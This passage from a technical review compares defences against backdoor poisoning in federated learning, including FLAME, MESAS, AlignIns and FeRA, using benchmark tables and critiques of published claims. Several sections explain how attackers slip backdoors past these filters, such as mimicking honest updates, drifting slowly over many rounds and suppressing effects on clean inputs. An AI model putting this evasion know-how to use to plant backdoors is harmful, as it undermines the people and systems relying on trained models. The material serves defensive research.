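Each layer affects the cosine between two updates in proportion to its share of their squared length. In the digit recogniser of McMahan and colleagues, the output layer has 2,010 of the 199,210 parameters, so if all parameters move by about the same amount, it contributes about 1% of the squared length. Suppose two clients' updates have a cosine of 0.667 in every layer. If one client then changes its output-layer update to point exactly opposite to the other's, the cosine in that layer falls to −1, but the cosine over the whole update falls only to 0.650.

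The obvious remedy is to compare layers separately. *FedSurrogate* (2026) computes the average cosine distance between clients in each layer, selects a few critical layers in every round, and clusters the clients using only those layers. This removes the dilution, but differences between honest clients can also concentrate in particular layers, as Yaldiz and colleagues found for the last layer. *FedSurrogate* therefore reports many false alarms from this step when clients' data differ, and uses it only as a first pass.

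There is little direct evidence on how FLAME handles localised backdoors. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tests defences against six attacks constrained to stay inconspicuous, including one that concentrates the backdoor in a few layers. It tests that attack against Multi-Krum and uses FLAME as a baseline for other attacks, including one that splits the trigger among several clients.

### Poisoned models that fill the gap

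Nguyen and colleagues tested small deviations themselves. If all malicious clients poison the same share of their data, their models tend to lie together at some distance from the honest ones, and the clustering can use the gap. The random poisoned data rates in their test on network traffic, with 80 malicious clients out of 200, closed this gap. The full results, in percent, were:

| | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Malicious share of rejected models | Honest share of accepted models |
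|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100 | 92.0 | 0 | 33.0 |
| Full FLAME | 0 | 100 | 5.7 | 33.3 |

If models had been rejected at random, about 40% of the rejected ones would have been malicious. The filter did far worse, probably because the malicious models shared the backdoor while the honest clients' traffic differed, so the densest majority formed around the attackers' models.

Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise with removing the backdoor. But main-task accuracy rose from 92% to 100%, which suggests that clipping contributed, since random noise has no obvious way of improving a model. The test did not include a run with clipping but no noise, which would settle the question.

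In another test, the attacker added random noise to its models to disguise them. A noise level of 0.034 changed the cosine distances without much harm to the backdoor, and FLAME still kept backdoor accuracy at 0%. The paper gives no figures for the filter in this case, so the later steps, rather than the filter, may again have stopped the backdoor.

If FreqFed's clustering failed in the same way, two thirds of the models in its average would be malicious, and FreqFed has no later step that would weaken them. The published tables for attackers who know FreqFed's filter do not cover this case, because the malicious clients in those experiments poison half of their data.

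### MESAS: six measures in every layer

Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, argue that a backdoor may be invisible in the cosine over the whole model and still show in another measure or in a single layer. Their defence, MESAS, computes six numbers for each client, once for the whole model and once for every layer:

- the cosine distance between the local model and the global model
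- the Euclidean distance between them
- the number of parameters that training increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change in any parameter
- the smallest change other than zero

The first of these differs from FLAME's measure, because it compares each client with G and never with another client. For short updates it is approximately

$$1 - \cos(W, G) \approx \frac{\|U_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2}$$

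so it mostly measures the length of the update. With G = (100, 0), the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) give local models at practically the same angle to G, although the updates are at a right angle to each other. Krauß and Dmitrienko use this kind of case to justify the third measure, which is 2 for the first update and 1 for the second. FLAME's pairwise comparison does not have this particular blind spot.

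Comparing the signs of two updates' parameters can reveal differences that barely affect their cosine. The updates (10, 1, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0.94, although three of their four parameters move in opposite directions. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) raises this objection to pairwise cosines and also compares signs.

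For each measure, MESAS takes the median over all clients as the honest value and checks whether the other values lie evenly around it. Suppose eleven honest clients have values between 1.0 and 1.2 and nine malicious ones have values near 2.0. The median is then close to 1.2, so the values below it are at most 0.2 away, while nearly all those above it are about 0.8 away. Statistical tests compare the means, variances and distributions of the distances on the two sides, and a further rule detects isolated extreme values. If any test shows a significant difference, MESAS splits the values into two clusters and marks the models in the smaller one. After checking all six measures, it removes the marked models and repeats the procedure until no test detects anything.

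This procedure assumes that honest values lie evenly around their median, instead of assuming that honest models point the same way. For a network with 18 layers, each pass makes 342 comparisons of means, variances and distributions across the individual layers and the whole model. With a significance threshold of 1%, three or four of them would raise a false alarm by chance. The threshold therefore has to be strict, and Krauß and Dmitrienko name choosing it as the main limitation of MESAS, because suitable values depended on how the data were distributed.

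### What MESAS found about FLAME

The main experiment used fully mixed CIFAR-10 data and 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The attacker poisoned 10% of each malicious client's data with a pixel pattern. Averaging all 20 models once, without a defence, gave a backdoor accuracy of 42.9%. It was 79.2% with FLAME and 1.9% with MESAS.

FLAME made the attack more successful, presumably because its filter rejected honest models. Averaging only the nine malicious models gave 83.0%, close to FLAME's result. Krauß and Dmitrienko also ran HDBSCAN on the cosine distances between updates, without clipping or noise. Their error rates fit a cluster of all nine malicious models and two of the eleven honest ones. A cluster of that size is the smallest possible majority of the 20 models, so the malicious models seem to have formed its core and two honest models completed it.

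This failure happened even though all clients had the same kind of data and did a lot of local training. Each client took 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so ηK was 4, about five times the highest value among the ten settings in which Syros and colleagues found strong backdoors. More training per round therefore does not guarantee that a backdoored update will point in a visibly different direction.

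The type of backdoor made a large difference. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent for attackers who did not adapt to the defence:

| Backdoor | No defence | Clustering alone | FLAME | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 42.9 | 74.6 | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| Trigger on correctly labelled images | 38.9 | 1.9 | 77.1 | 3.7 |
| Natural feature as trigger | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Rare images | 6.6 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 2.6 |
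| Changed labels, no trigger | 49.2 | 65.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Pattern blended over the image | 3.6 | 67.7 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

FLAME stopped the attack with changed labels, which causes extreme deviations in the last layer. Using FLAME was worse than using no defence when the attack relied on a pixel pattern, rare images or correctly labelled images.

The two cosine-based methods give very different results in several rows, although Krauß and Dmitrienko say that both use the same underlying measure. This may be because, by their description, the plain clustering compares updates while FLAME compares local models. The cluster settings may also differ.

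A team testing a competitor's defence produced these figures from a single round in which 9 of 20 clients were malicious, the most that leaves an honest majority, so the figures do not show that FLAME usually fails. But FLAME's clipping and noise were both active when backdoor accuracy reached 79.2%, so they cannot be relied on to stop a backdoor that the filter misses.

In the test with correctly labelled images, MESAS removed all the malicious models but also about four fifths of the honest ones. FoolsGold, which uses only the output layer, matched MESAS on the pixel pattern, with a backdoor accuracy of 1.9%. When the attacker kept that layer similar to an honest client's, backdoor accuracy rose to 63.5% under FoolsGold but was still only 2.0% under MESAS. A defence that relies on one fixed layer therefore works well only when the backdoor is detectable in that layer.

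### Adding the Manhattan distance

*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses three measures: the Euclidean length of the update, the cosine between the local and the global model, and the Manhattan length (the sum of the absolute changes in all parameters). The updates (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 2, but their Manhattan lengths are 4 and 2. Comparing the two lengths shows whether an update changes many parameters slightly or a few strongly.

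The paper gives a different justification. It proves that, as the number of dimensions d grows, the gap between the largest and smallest Manhattan distances grows faster than the Euclidean gap by a factor of √d. But typical Manhattan distances also grow faster by a factor of √d, so relative to typical distances, the gap shrinks at the same rate for both metrics. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the Manhattan distance to discriminate better.

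The defence calculates how much each client differs from all the others on the three measures. It then combines the three differences into a score using whitening, which rescales them and accounts for their correlations. A long update normally has both a large Euclidean and a large Manhattan length, so a client stands out more if only one of them is unusual. The server removes a fixed fraction of the clients, choosing those with the most unusual scores.

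Huang and colleagues tested every combination of the measures on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data. The first attack scales up its updates, the second limits their length by projected gradient descent, and the third does the same with a backdoor for rare images. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent:

| Measures | Scaled updates | Limited length | Limited length, rare images |
|---|---|---|---|
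| Cosine | 2.2 | 30.0 | 66.8 |
| Euclidean | 0.6 | 17.8 | 54.1 |
| Manhattan | 0.6 | 25.6 | 64.8 |
| Cosine and Euclidean | 0.6 | 16.1 | 63.8 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 1.1 | 28.6 | 67.4 |
| Cosine and Manhattan | 1.7 | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

Each measure used alone stops the scaled updates but fails against the attack that uses rare images, which reached 55.1% backdoor accuracy without a defence. Against that attack, backdoor accuracy was 66.8% with cosine alone and 6.6% with the Manhattan length added. The whitening matters as much as the choice of measures. With all three measures but a simpler normalisation instead of whitening, backdoor accuracy against the same attack was 62.2%.

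The "cosine" row does not test FLAME's filter, because this cosine is again taken between each local model and the global one. It mostly reflects length, so it should be nearly interchangeable with the Euclidean measure, but combining the Manhattan length with one gives 6.6% and with the other 67.4%. Either the component of the update along G matters more than the approximation suggests, or the results vary greatly from run to run. The table doesn't report the spread, so we can't rule out a single favourable run.

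In this comparison, FLAME limited backdoor accuracy to 5.1% against the rare images, but main-task accuracy fell to 81.4%, from 87.1% without a defence. With the three measures, main-task accuracy was 86.9%. When the trigger was split among several clients and 40% of the participants were malicious, backdoor accuracy was 37.2% with FLAME and 10.0% with the three measures.

Both multi-measure defences date from 2023. That year, Krauß and Dmitrienko reported that no attacker they tried could imitate honest models on all six of their measures. Researchers have since published attacks designed to evade such detectors, including one in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* by Krauß, König and colleagues.

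### Is a hidden backdoor also a weak one?

Nguyen and colleagues reply that a backdoor close enough to honest updates to pass the filter is also weak enough for the noise to remove. The signal-and-noise model supports the link between closeness and weakness to some extent, since a smaller B means both a smaller angle and a smaller push towards the backdoor.

But the length of the backdoor part is a poor measure of its effect on the network's answers. In the MESAS experiment with the pixel pattern, clustering by cosine could not separate the malicious local models from the honest ones, yet the malicious models gave the attacker's answer to 85% of triggered inputs on average. The rate was still 43% after a single round of averaging with eleven honest models.

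Even a weak contribution can grow over many rounds. With S = 1, N = 0.5 and B = 0.05, the backdoor part has about 18% of the length of a malicious update. If a tenth of the accepted clients are malicious, each round moves the global model towards the backdoor by about 1.8% of a typical update's length. Whether this adds up depends on how quickly honest training erodes the backdoor. If each round adds an amount a and honest training removes a fraction r of what is there, the total approaches

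$$\frac{a}{r}$$

With r = 10%, the backdoor settles at 18% of an update's length, no more than a single malicious client contributes in one round. With r = 1%, it reaches 180%. The argument that a stealthier backdoor must be weaker therefore depends on r, the rate at which a backdoor fades from the model, and a one-round test can't measure that rate.

FLAME's noise does little to stop such a drift directly. Over 100 rounds without erosion, the drift reaches 180% of an update's length, while the noise along the backdoor's direction reaches only 1% or 10%, depending on the dataset. To match the drift, the noise would need a standard deviation of 18% of an update's length in every parameter. In a network with 2.7 million parameters, the noise vector added in each round would then be about 300 times as long as a typical update. Noise may destroy a backdoor sooner by disturbing the whole network,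 but that also risks harming performance on the main task.

Clipping and noise alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on its main task. Huang and colleagues found that they lowered main-task accuracy from 87.1% to 73.8%, while backdoor accuracy for rare images fell only from 55.1% to 53.1%. Against the split trigger, backdoor accuracy was zero, but the model classified only 10% of ordinary images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes.

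Small contributions can accumulate over a long attack. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that an attacker controlling 0.1% of the clients could plant a backdoor by taking part in enough rounds. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested FLAME against six 100-round attacks on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data. Backdoor accuracy was between 12.5% and 18.4% with FLAME, compared with 89.8% to 95.2% without a defence. FLAME greatly reduced backdoor accuracy, but not to the 0% that Nguyen and colleagues usually report.

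In the same test, FLAME lowered main-task accuracy by 2.6 to 3.9 points under attack and by 0.8 points without one. Noise at its usual level can't explain the whole loss under attack. Attackers may have raised the median update length, which would also raise the noise, or the filter may have rejected more honest models than it did without an attack.

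## Independent tests and detectors that measure something else

FLAME and FreqFed both performed nearly perfectly in tests where their designers chose the attacks, the data and the training settings. BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, tests many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its results cover FLAME and FoolsGold but not FreqFed.

### FLAME in 300 rounds of attack

The CIFAR-10 test has 100 clients, and the server picks ten of them at random in each round. A Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5 divides the images unevenly. The attacker controls ten clients, which attack whenever the server picks them. The global model first trains for 2,000 rounds without an attack, reaching 74% main-task accuracy, and then for another 300 with the defence switched on. The attack starts after that and lasts 300 rounds.

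The table gives backdoor accuracy, in percent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last two columns give the precision and recall of FLAME's filter in rounds with at least one malicious client. Precision is again the share of rejected models that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious models that the filter rejects. Multi-Krum has an unfair advantage because Dao and colleagues supply it with the number of malicious models in each round.

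| Attack | No defence | FoolsGold | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FLAME's precision | FLAME's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2 | 86.5 | 12.2 | 84.2 | 4.1 | 11.5 |
| Pattern split among clients | 37.8 | 22.6 | 3.4 | 49.6 | 11.7 | 35.6 |
| Rare images | 46.6 | 14.5 | 35.4 | 58.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 100.0 | 60.5 | 99.6 | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.1 | 11.1 |

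FLAME raises backdoor accuracy in four of the five rows and leaves it unchanged in the other. Dao and colleagues call this "partial mitigation", which is too favorable a description.

FLAME's filter does worse than chance, with a precision of 4.1% against the fixed pattern. Rejecting models at random would give a precision of about 15%, because that is the average share of malicious clients in the two thirds or so of rounds that have any. FLAME's precision and recall imply that it rejected about four of the ten models, the most that its majority rule allows, and that nearly all the rejected models were honest. This raises the malicious share from 15% of the submitted models to about 22% of the accepted ones.

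The attackers almost never had a majority, since six or more malicious clients appear in only about three rounds in 100,000. A more likely explanation is that detection gets harder once the backdoor works. Each malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 images in a batch. The global model then already gives the attacker's answer on those 20 images, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the malicious update is roughly 44/64 = 0.69 times as long as an honest one. In the signal-and-noise model with very different clients (S = 1, N = 9), the squared distance is 18 between two honest updates but only 13.4 between an honest update and this shortened one. A filter on whole models would therefore treat the malicious model as more typical than the honest ones. This would explain a precision below chance, but not how the backdoor first got in.

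The same effect complicates the comparison with Multi-Krum, which found 83% of the malicious models. Each defence trains its own global model. If the defence keeps the backdoor out of that model, malicious clients have to keep trying to insert it, so their updates remain easy to spot.

No filter on updates can stop the part of the IBA attack that works without poisoning. IBA trains a small network that produces a trigger for each image, and Dao and colleagues found that these triggers fooled the model in up to 60% of cases before any client had poisoned it. Multi-Krum rejected 82% of IBA's malicious models, but backdoor accuracy was still 100%.

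The benchmark also measured how long a backdoor survives. Under plain averaging, the fixed pattern still worked more than half the time for 263 rounds after the attack ended. A higher server learning rate made the attack succeed sooner and the backdoor fade sooner. One would expect this if the rate multiplies both what attackers add in each round and what honest training removes.

A second image test uses FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Each of the 3,550 clients is one writer, and the server picks 30 clients per round. FLAME rejected 69.4% of the malicious models that used a fixed pattern, but its precision was 13.5%, barely above the roughly 10% expected from random rejection. It found only 7.0% of the attackers who used rare images. Dao and colleagues do not report FLAME's backdoor accuracy on this dataset.

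Without an attack, main-task accuracy was 72.6% with FLAME and 74.8% with plain averaging, although FLAME rejected 39.3% of the models in rounds where every client was honest. With FoolsGold, main-task accuracy was 10.2%. The appendix prints these figures under a FEMNIST heading, but 10.2% is close to the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so it isn't clear which dataset the figures describe.

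Dao and colleagues also attacked two language models, a next-word predictor for Reddit and ALBERT, a small transformer that they fine-tuned to classify tweets as positive or negative. The attackers poisoned all of their data and scaled up their updates. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time and still did for 200 rounds after the attack. Honest fine-tuning can therefore be very slow to remove a backdoor, and one that a filter misses early may remain after there are no more poisoned updates to catch. FLAME's results in the benchmark come only from images, so they don't show how well it protects a language model.

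### Relatives of FLAME in another comparison

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* criticises pairwise cosine similarity for missing fine detail and names FLAME among the defences that use it, but it tests neither FLAME nor FreqFed. The defences most similar to these two in its tables are FoolsGold and the defence by Huang and colleagues that combines cosine, Euclidean and Manhattan measures.

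The main tests have 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 take part in each of the 150 rounds. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the attackers poison half of their data. Each cell gives the percentage for evenly mixed data and then the one for non-IID data (α = 0.5), which comes from the supplement to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. Neurotoxin is an attack that changes only parameters that mattered little in the previous round. AlignIns is the paper's own defence, and the perfect filter is a hypothetical one that removes every malicious update and no others.

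| Defence | Main task, no attack | Backdoor, patch | Backdoor, split patch | Backdoor, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 85.1 | 67.6 / 86.3 | 70.4 / 71.6 | 79.4 / 76.6 |
| FoolsGold | 89.5 / 86.0 | 68.8 / 83.3 | 60.7 / 63.6 | 2.8 / 1.5 |
| Three measures | 89.2 / 82.0 | 93.9 / 95.7 | 51.3 / 43.7 | 83.9 / 98.9 |
| AlignIns | 88.6 / 83.8 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 2.1 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 2.1 |
| Perfect filter | 89.5 / 85.1 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 1.8 |

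FoolsGold stops Neurotoxin, whose malicious updates resemble one another because they all change the same parameters, but it hardly affects the patch attack. The combination of three measures had done very well in its designers' own tests, but the patch attack is more successful against it than against a system with no defence.

In a larger test with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, FoolsGold failed against the patch. Backdoor accuracy was 99.99% on both mixed and non-IID data, and main-task accuracy was 83.0% on mixed data and 68.0% on non-IID data. With AlignIns, backdoor accuracy was 0.9% on mixed data and 1.9% on non-IID data, and main-task accuracy was 85.0% and 79.5%, respectively.

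These results can't replace a test of FLAME, because FoolsGold uses the opposite of FLAME's rule and the combined defence doesn't compare the clients' update directions with one another.

### Why the results disagree

Nguyen and colleagues report 0% backdoor accuracy for FLAME on CIFAR-10, while BackFed reports 84.2% with a simple patch as the trigger. Both figures may be correct, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect the filter.

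The length of the attack probably matters most. FLAME's test on non-IID CIFAR-10 data covers one late round, when the global model is still clean. Malicious clients then have the whole backdoor to learn, so their updates are at their most conspicuous. In an attack lasting 300 rounds, a few malicious updates missed early on are enough to put part of the backdoor into the global model, which makes later malicious updates less conspicuous.

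The number of clients per round matters too. The FLAME paper usually used 100, while BackFed's CIFAR-10 test uses ten. A majority of ten is six, and whether six models look like one dense group depends heavily on which clients the server picks. If one of the six is malicious, it makes up a sixth of the average. The malicious share also varies more from round to round. It averages 10%, but in about 6% of rounds at least three of the ten clients are malicious.

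Client selection can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In the original experiments with split triggers, all the attackers took part in the same round. When the server picks clients at random, the fragments arrive in different rounds. Dao and colleagues found that under these conditions the attack was much weaker than one with a fixed pattern of the same size.

Papers also differ in whether the malicious clients share one dataset, and they often don't report this. When the clients share a dataset, their updates have in common some of the noise that would otherwise differ between clients, so they form a tighter group. BackFed gives each malicious client its own data, which should make the malicious clients harder for FoolsGold to detect.

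Some of the disagreement comes from errors and differences in code. Dao and colleagues found that most attacks add the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker could only alter the original image. The official A3FL code lets poisoned images take impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker once the team fixed this. The code for 3DFed, an attack that Fereidooni and colleagues used against FreqFed, implements the DeepSight defence incorrectly, which makes DeepSight look worse at finding malicious models. Tests also use different local training settings, which can determine whether FLAME works at all.

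Results for FoolsGold show that a single percentage for a defence means little without the attack, the data and the number of rounds. The FLAME and FreqFed papers report contradictory results for it on CIFAR-10, and in BackFed its backdoor accuracy on that dataset ranged from 14.5% to 100%, depending on the attack. The 14.5% is an average over the last 30 rounds of an experiment in which backdoor accuracy peaked at 92.3%, so even that figure makes FoolsGold look more effective than it was.

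### AlignIns: the signs of the largest parameters

AlignIns still assumes that honest clients agree with one another, but it looks for the agreement in a different place. It needs no data on the server and works in five steps:

1. For each client, it computes the cosine between the update and the global model:

$$\omega_i = \frac{U_i \cdot G}{\|U_i\|\,\|G\|}$$

2. For each parameter, it takes a vote on whether the parameter should rise or fall. The result is a vector of principal signs:

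$$p = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sgn}(U_i)\right)$$

3. For each client, it takes the k parameters with the largest changes and computes the share whose sign agrees with the vote:

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{\left\|(\operatorname{sgn}(U_i) - p) \odot \operatorname{Top}_k(U_i)\right\|_0}{k}$$

4. It measures how many standard deviations each client's ω and ρ lie from the median, and rejects clients that are more than one standard deviation away on either.
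5. It clips the accepted updates to their median length and averages them.

In step 3, Top_k is a list of ones and zeros that marks the k largest changes, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. In the experiments, k is 30% of all parameters.

Step 1 is the comparison that CosDefense makes, but over the whole model instead of the last layer. Step 3 is the new part. Take five clients with four parameters each:

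| Client | Update | Agreement, all signs | Agreement, two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4, 1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| B | (4, 5, 1, −1) | 75% | 100% |
| C | (5, 5, −1, 1) | 75% | 100% |
| D | (4, 4, 1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| E (malicious) | (5, −4, 1, 1) | 75% | 50% |

The vote is positive for every parameter. If all signs count, E is no more unusual than B and C, which disagree with the vote on a small change. If only the two largest changes count, E is the only client that disagrees, and it lies 2.5 standard deviations from the median. Ignoring small changes also reduces dilution, which *FedSurrogate* addresses by clustering on a few selected layers, but it means step 3 would miss a backdoor confined to small changes.

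The paper also switched the parts of AlignIns on one at a time, again on CIFAR-10 with a patch. Each cell gives main-task accuracy and then backdoor accuracy, in percent:

| Parts | Mixed data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall direction only | 88.6 / 3.8 | 83.9 / 77.6 |
| Signs only | 88.6 / 2.9 | 80.7 / 94.1 |
| Both | 88.1 / 2.0 | 83.7 / 47.0 |
| Both, then clipping | 88.1 / 2.4 | 82.9 / 1.7 |

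On mixed data, either measure is enough. On non-IID data, using both still leaves backdoor accuracy at 47.0%, and clipping is decisive. In FLAME's experiments, too, the later steps succeeded where the filter alone had failed. Clipping may also help the filter by keeping the global model clean, so that malicious updates continue to stand out in later rounds.

The results are sensitive to the thresholds. If the honest values followed a normal distribution and the two measures were independent, a limit of one standard deviation on each would keep only 0.68² ≈ 46% of honest clients. A looser limit admits attackers, and at two standard deviations, backdoor accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 57.5% with a patch and 81.3% with projected gradient descent. A stricter limit can also raise backdoor accuracy, which went from 2.3% to 63.6% under projected gradient descent when the limit for overall direction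 was halved and the limit for signs stayed at one. The paper describes the effect of stricter limits as slight, which doesn't fit that figure.

The paper also proves a bound on the damage. Let m of n clients be malicious, with m < n/(3 + ε) for some positive ε. Let $\hat{u}$ be the update that the server ends up with and $\bar{u}$ the average honest update. Then, with wide enough thresholds and a small enough learning rate,

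$$\|\hat{u} - \bar{u}\|^2 \le \left(1 + \frac{m}{n-2m}\right)\left(\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+1\right)(2\bar\nu + \bar\zeta) + 8c^2\right)$$

where $\bar\nu$ measures batch noise, $\bar\zeta$ the differences between clients' data, and c is the clipping bound. This is too weak to say anything about backdoors. After clipping, $\hat{u}$ can't be longer than c. As long as $\bar{u}$ is no longer than 1.8c, which it normally won't be because averaging cancels noise, the two can be at most 2.8c apart, and 2.8² is less than 8. The bound would therefore hold even if every accepted update were malicious.

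An attacker who knows the defence would try to score near the median on both measures. Neither of the two informed attackers the paper tests does this. The first copies the signs of a random honest update, but its largest changes are still in unusual places. The second copies the principal signs exactly and is caught by its perfect score, because AlignIns rejects values that are too high as well as too low. Backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.3% for the first and 1.8% for the second. A client that aimed for the typical degree of sign agreement would be a harder test.

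### FeRA: activations that move too little

*Defending the Edge* presents a defence, FeRA, that does not assume a malicious client's parameters will look like outliers. It argues that a backdoor has to work reliably over many rounds, so malicious clients push triggered inputs towards one fixed region inside the network, and their activations (the values the network computes internally) vary less than those of honest clients.

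The server needs 64 clean inputs, which according to the paper need not resemble the clients' data. It runs every local model and the global model on them and records the activations in the layer just before the output. With one row per input, these form a matrix $H_i$ for client i and $H_G$ for the global model. FeRA then computes

$$\Delta_i = H_i - H_G, \qquad \sigma_i = \lambda_{\max}(\operatorname{cov}(\Delta_i)), \qquad \delta_i = \|\Delta_i\|_F$$

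Here $\sigma_i$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance of the shift along the direction where it varies most, and $\delta_i$ is the total size of the shift. FeRA rescales both using their median and spread across clients, then adds them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the paper's measurements, the five largest eigenvalues were on average 68% lower for malicious clients than for honest ones.

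FeRA marks a client for a low score only if the client's whole model also has an unusually low cosine with the global model and an unusually high cosine with some other client's model. A separate rule marks clients whose $\sigma_i$ is far too high, to catch scaled-up updates. FeRA multiplies the marked updates by a small factor before averaging instead of removing them.

As in MESAS, a low cosine between a local model and the global model mostly reflects a long update. FeRA's main rule therefore flags clients that resemble another client and whose parameters changed a lot while their activations on clean inputs changed very little, which is a sensible description of a hidden backdoor.

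The FeRA paper reports an average backdoor accuracy of 1.67% on non-IID data, with main-task accuracy within 1.5% of the level without an attack. But its main rule flags a client only if it shows all three signs, so an attacker can evade the rule by avoiding any one of them. For example, shorter updates raise the cosine with the global model, and a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble. Honest clients can also have low variance, such as when the global model already handles their data well, and FeRA relies on the other two signs to avoid flagging them. It also assumes that most clients are honest, because attackers in the majority would control the median.

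### Comparing what models compute

Two networks can have very different parameters and still behave alike. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue et al., 2025) therefore compares which inputs each client's model represents as similar, instead of comparing parameters. It assumes that these similarities match across honest clients' models, rather than that honest updates point in the same direction.

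The server needs clean test data with an equal number of examples from each class. It runs each local model on the sample and computes the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of inputs. Suppose the sample consists of two cats and a ship:

| | Cat 1 – cat 2 | Cat 1 – ship | Cat 2 – ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Client B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Client C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

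A and B both put the cats together and the ship apart, though B does so less sharply. C puts the second cat with the ship. To compare two clients, the server takes their lists of distances, u and v, and computes the Pearson distance, which is one minus their correlation:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)(v_k - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2}}$$

It is almost 0 between A and B, because the correlation ignores the overall scale, and about 1.13 between A and C.

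To find outliers, Zhang and colleagues use the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the space is around a client with how densely packed it is around the client's nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(c) = \frac{1}{|N(c)|}\sum_{c' \in N(c)} \frac{\operatorname{density}(c')}{\operatorname{density}(c)}$$

N(c) is the set of c's nearest neighbours, which contains half of all the clients still under consideration. The factor is close to 1 for a client inside a dense group and higher for a client outside it. The server removes every client whose factor is above a threshold and repeats the calculation, since obvious attackers can make less obvious ones look normal. Because a neighbourhood contains half of the clients, a malicious minority can't fill one by itself, so even a tight group of attackers has honest neighbours and stands out from them. This again requires an honest majority.

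Zhang and colleagues tested 30 attack configurations on image and text classification. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.6%. They found that a fixed threshold did not work when clients' data differed or many clients were malicious, so they added a rule that lowers it in those cases. Non-IID data is a problem here too, because an honest client with only pictures of ships may have a list of distances that looks odd.

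FeRA and the method of Zhang and colleagues share a more basic weakness because they use clean inputs. The server doesn't know the trigger, so it can only observe how a backdoor affects inputs without it. In the linear example used earlier for FLAME, comparing outputs on clean inputs could not distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one. Both methods depend on the side effects that backdoor training usually has on clean inputs. An attacker with full control of its clients can try to suppress these effects, for example by penalising any difference from a clean model's outputs on clean data.
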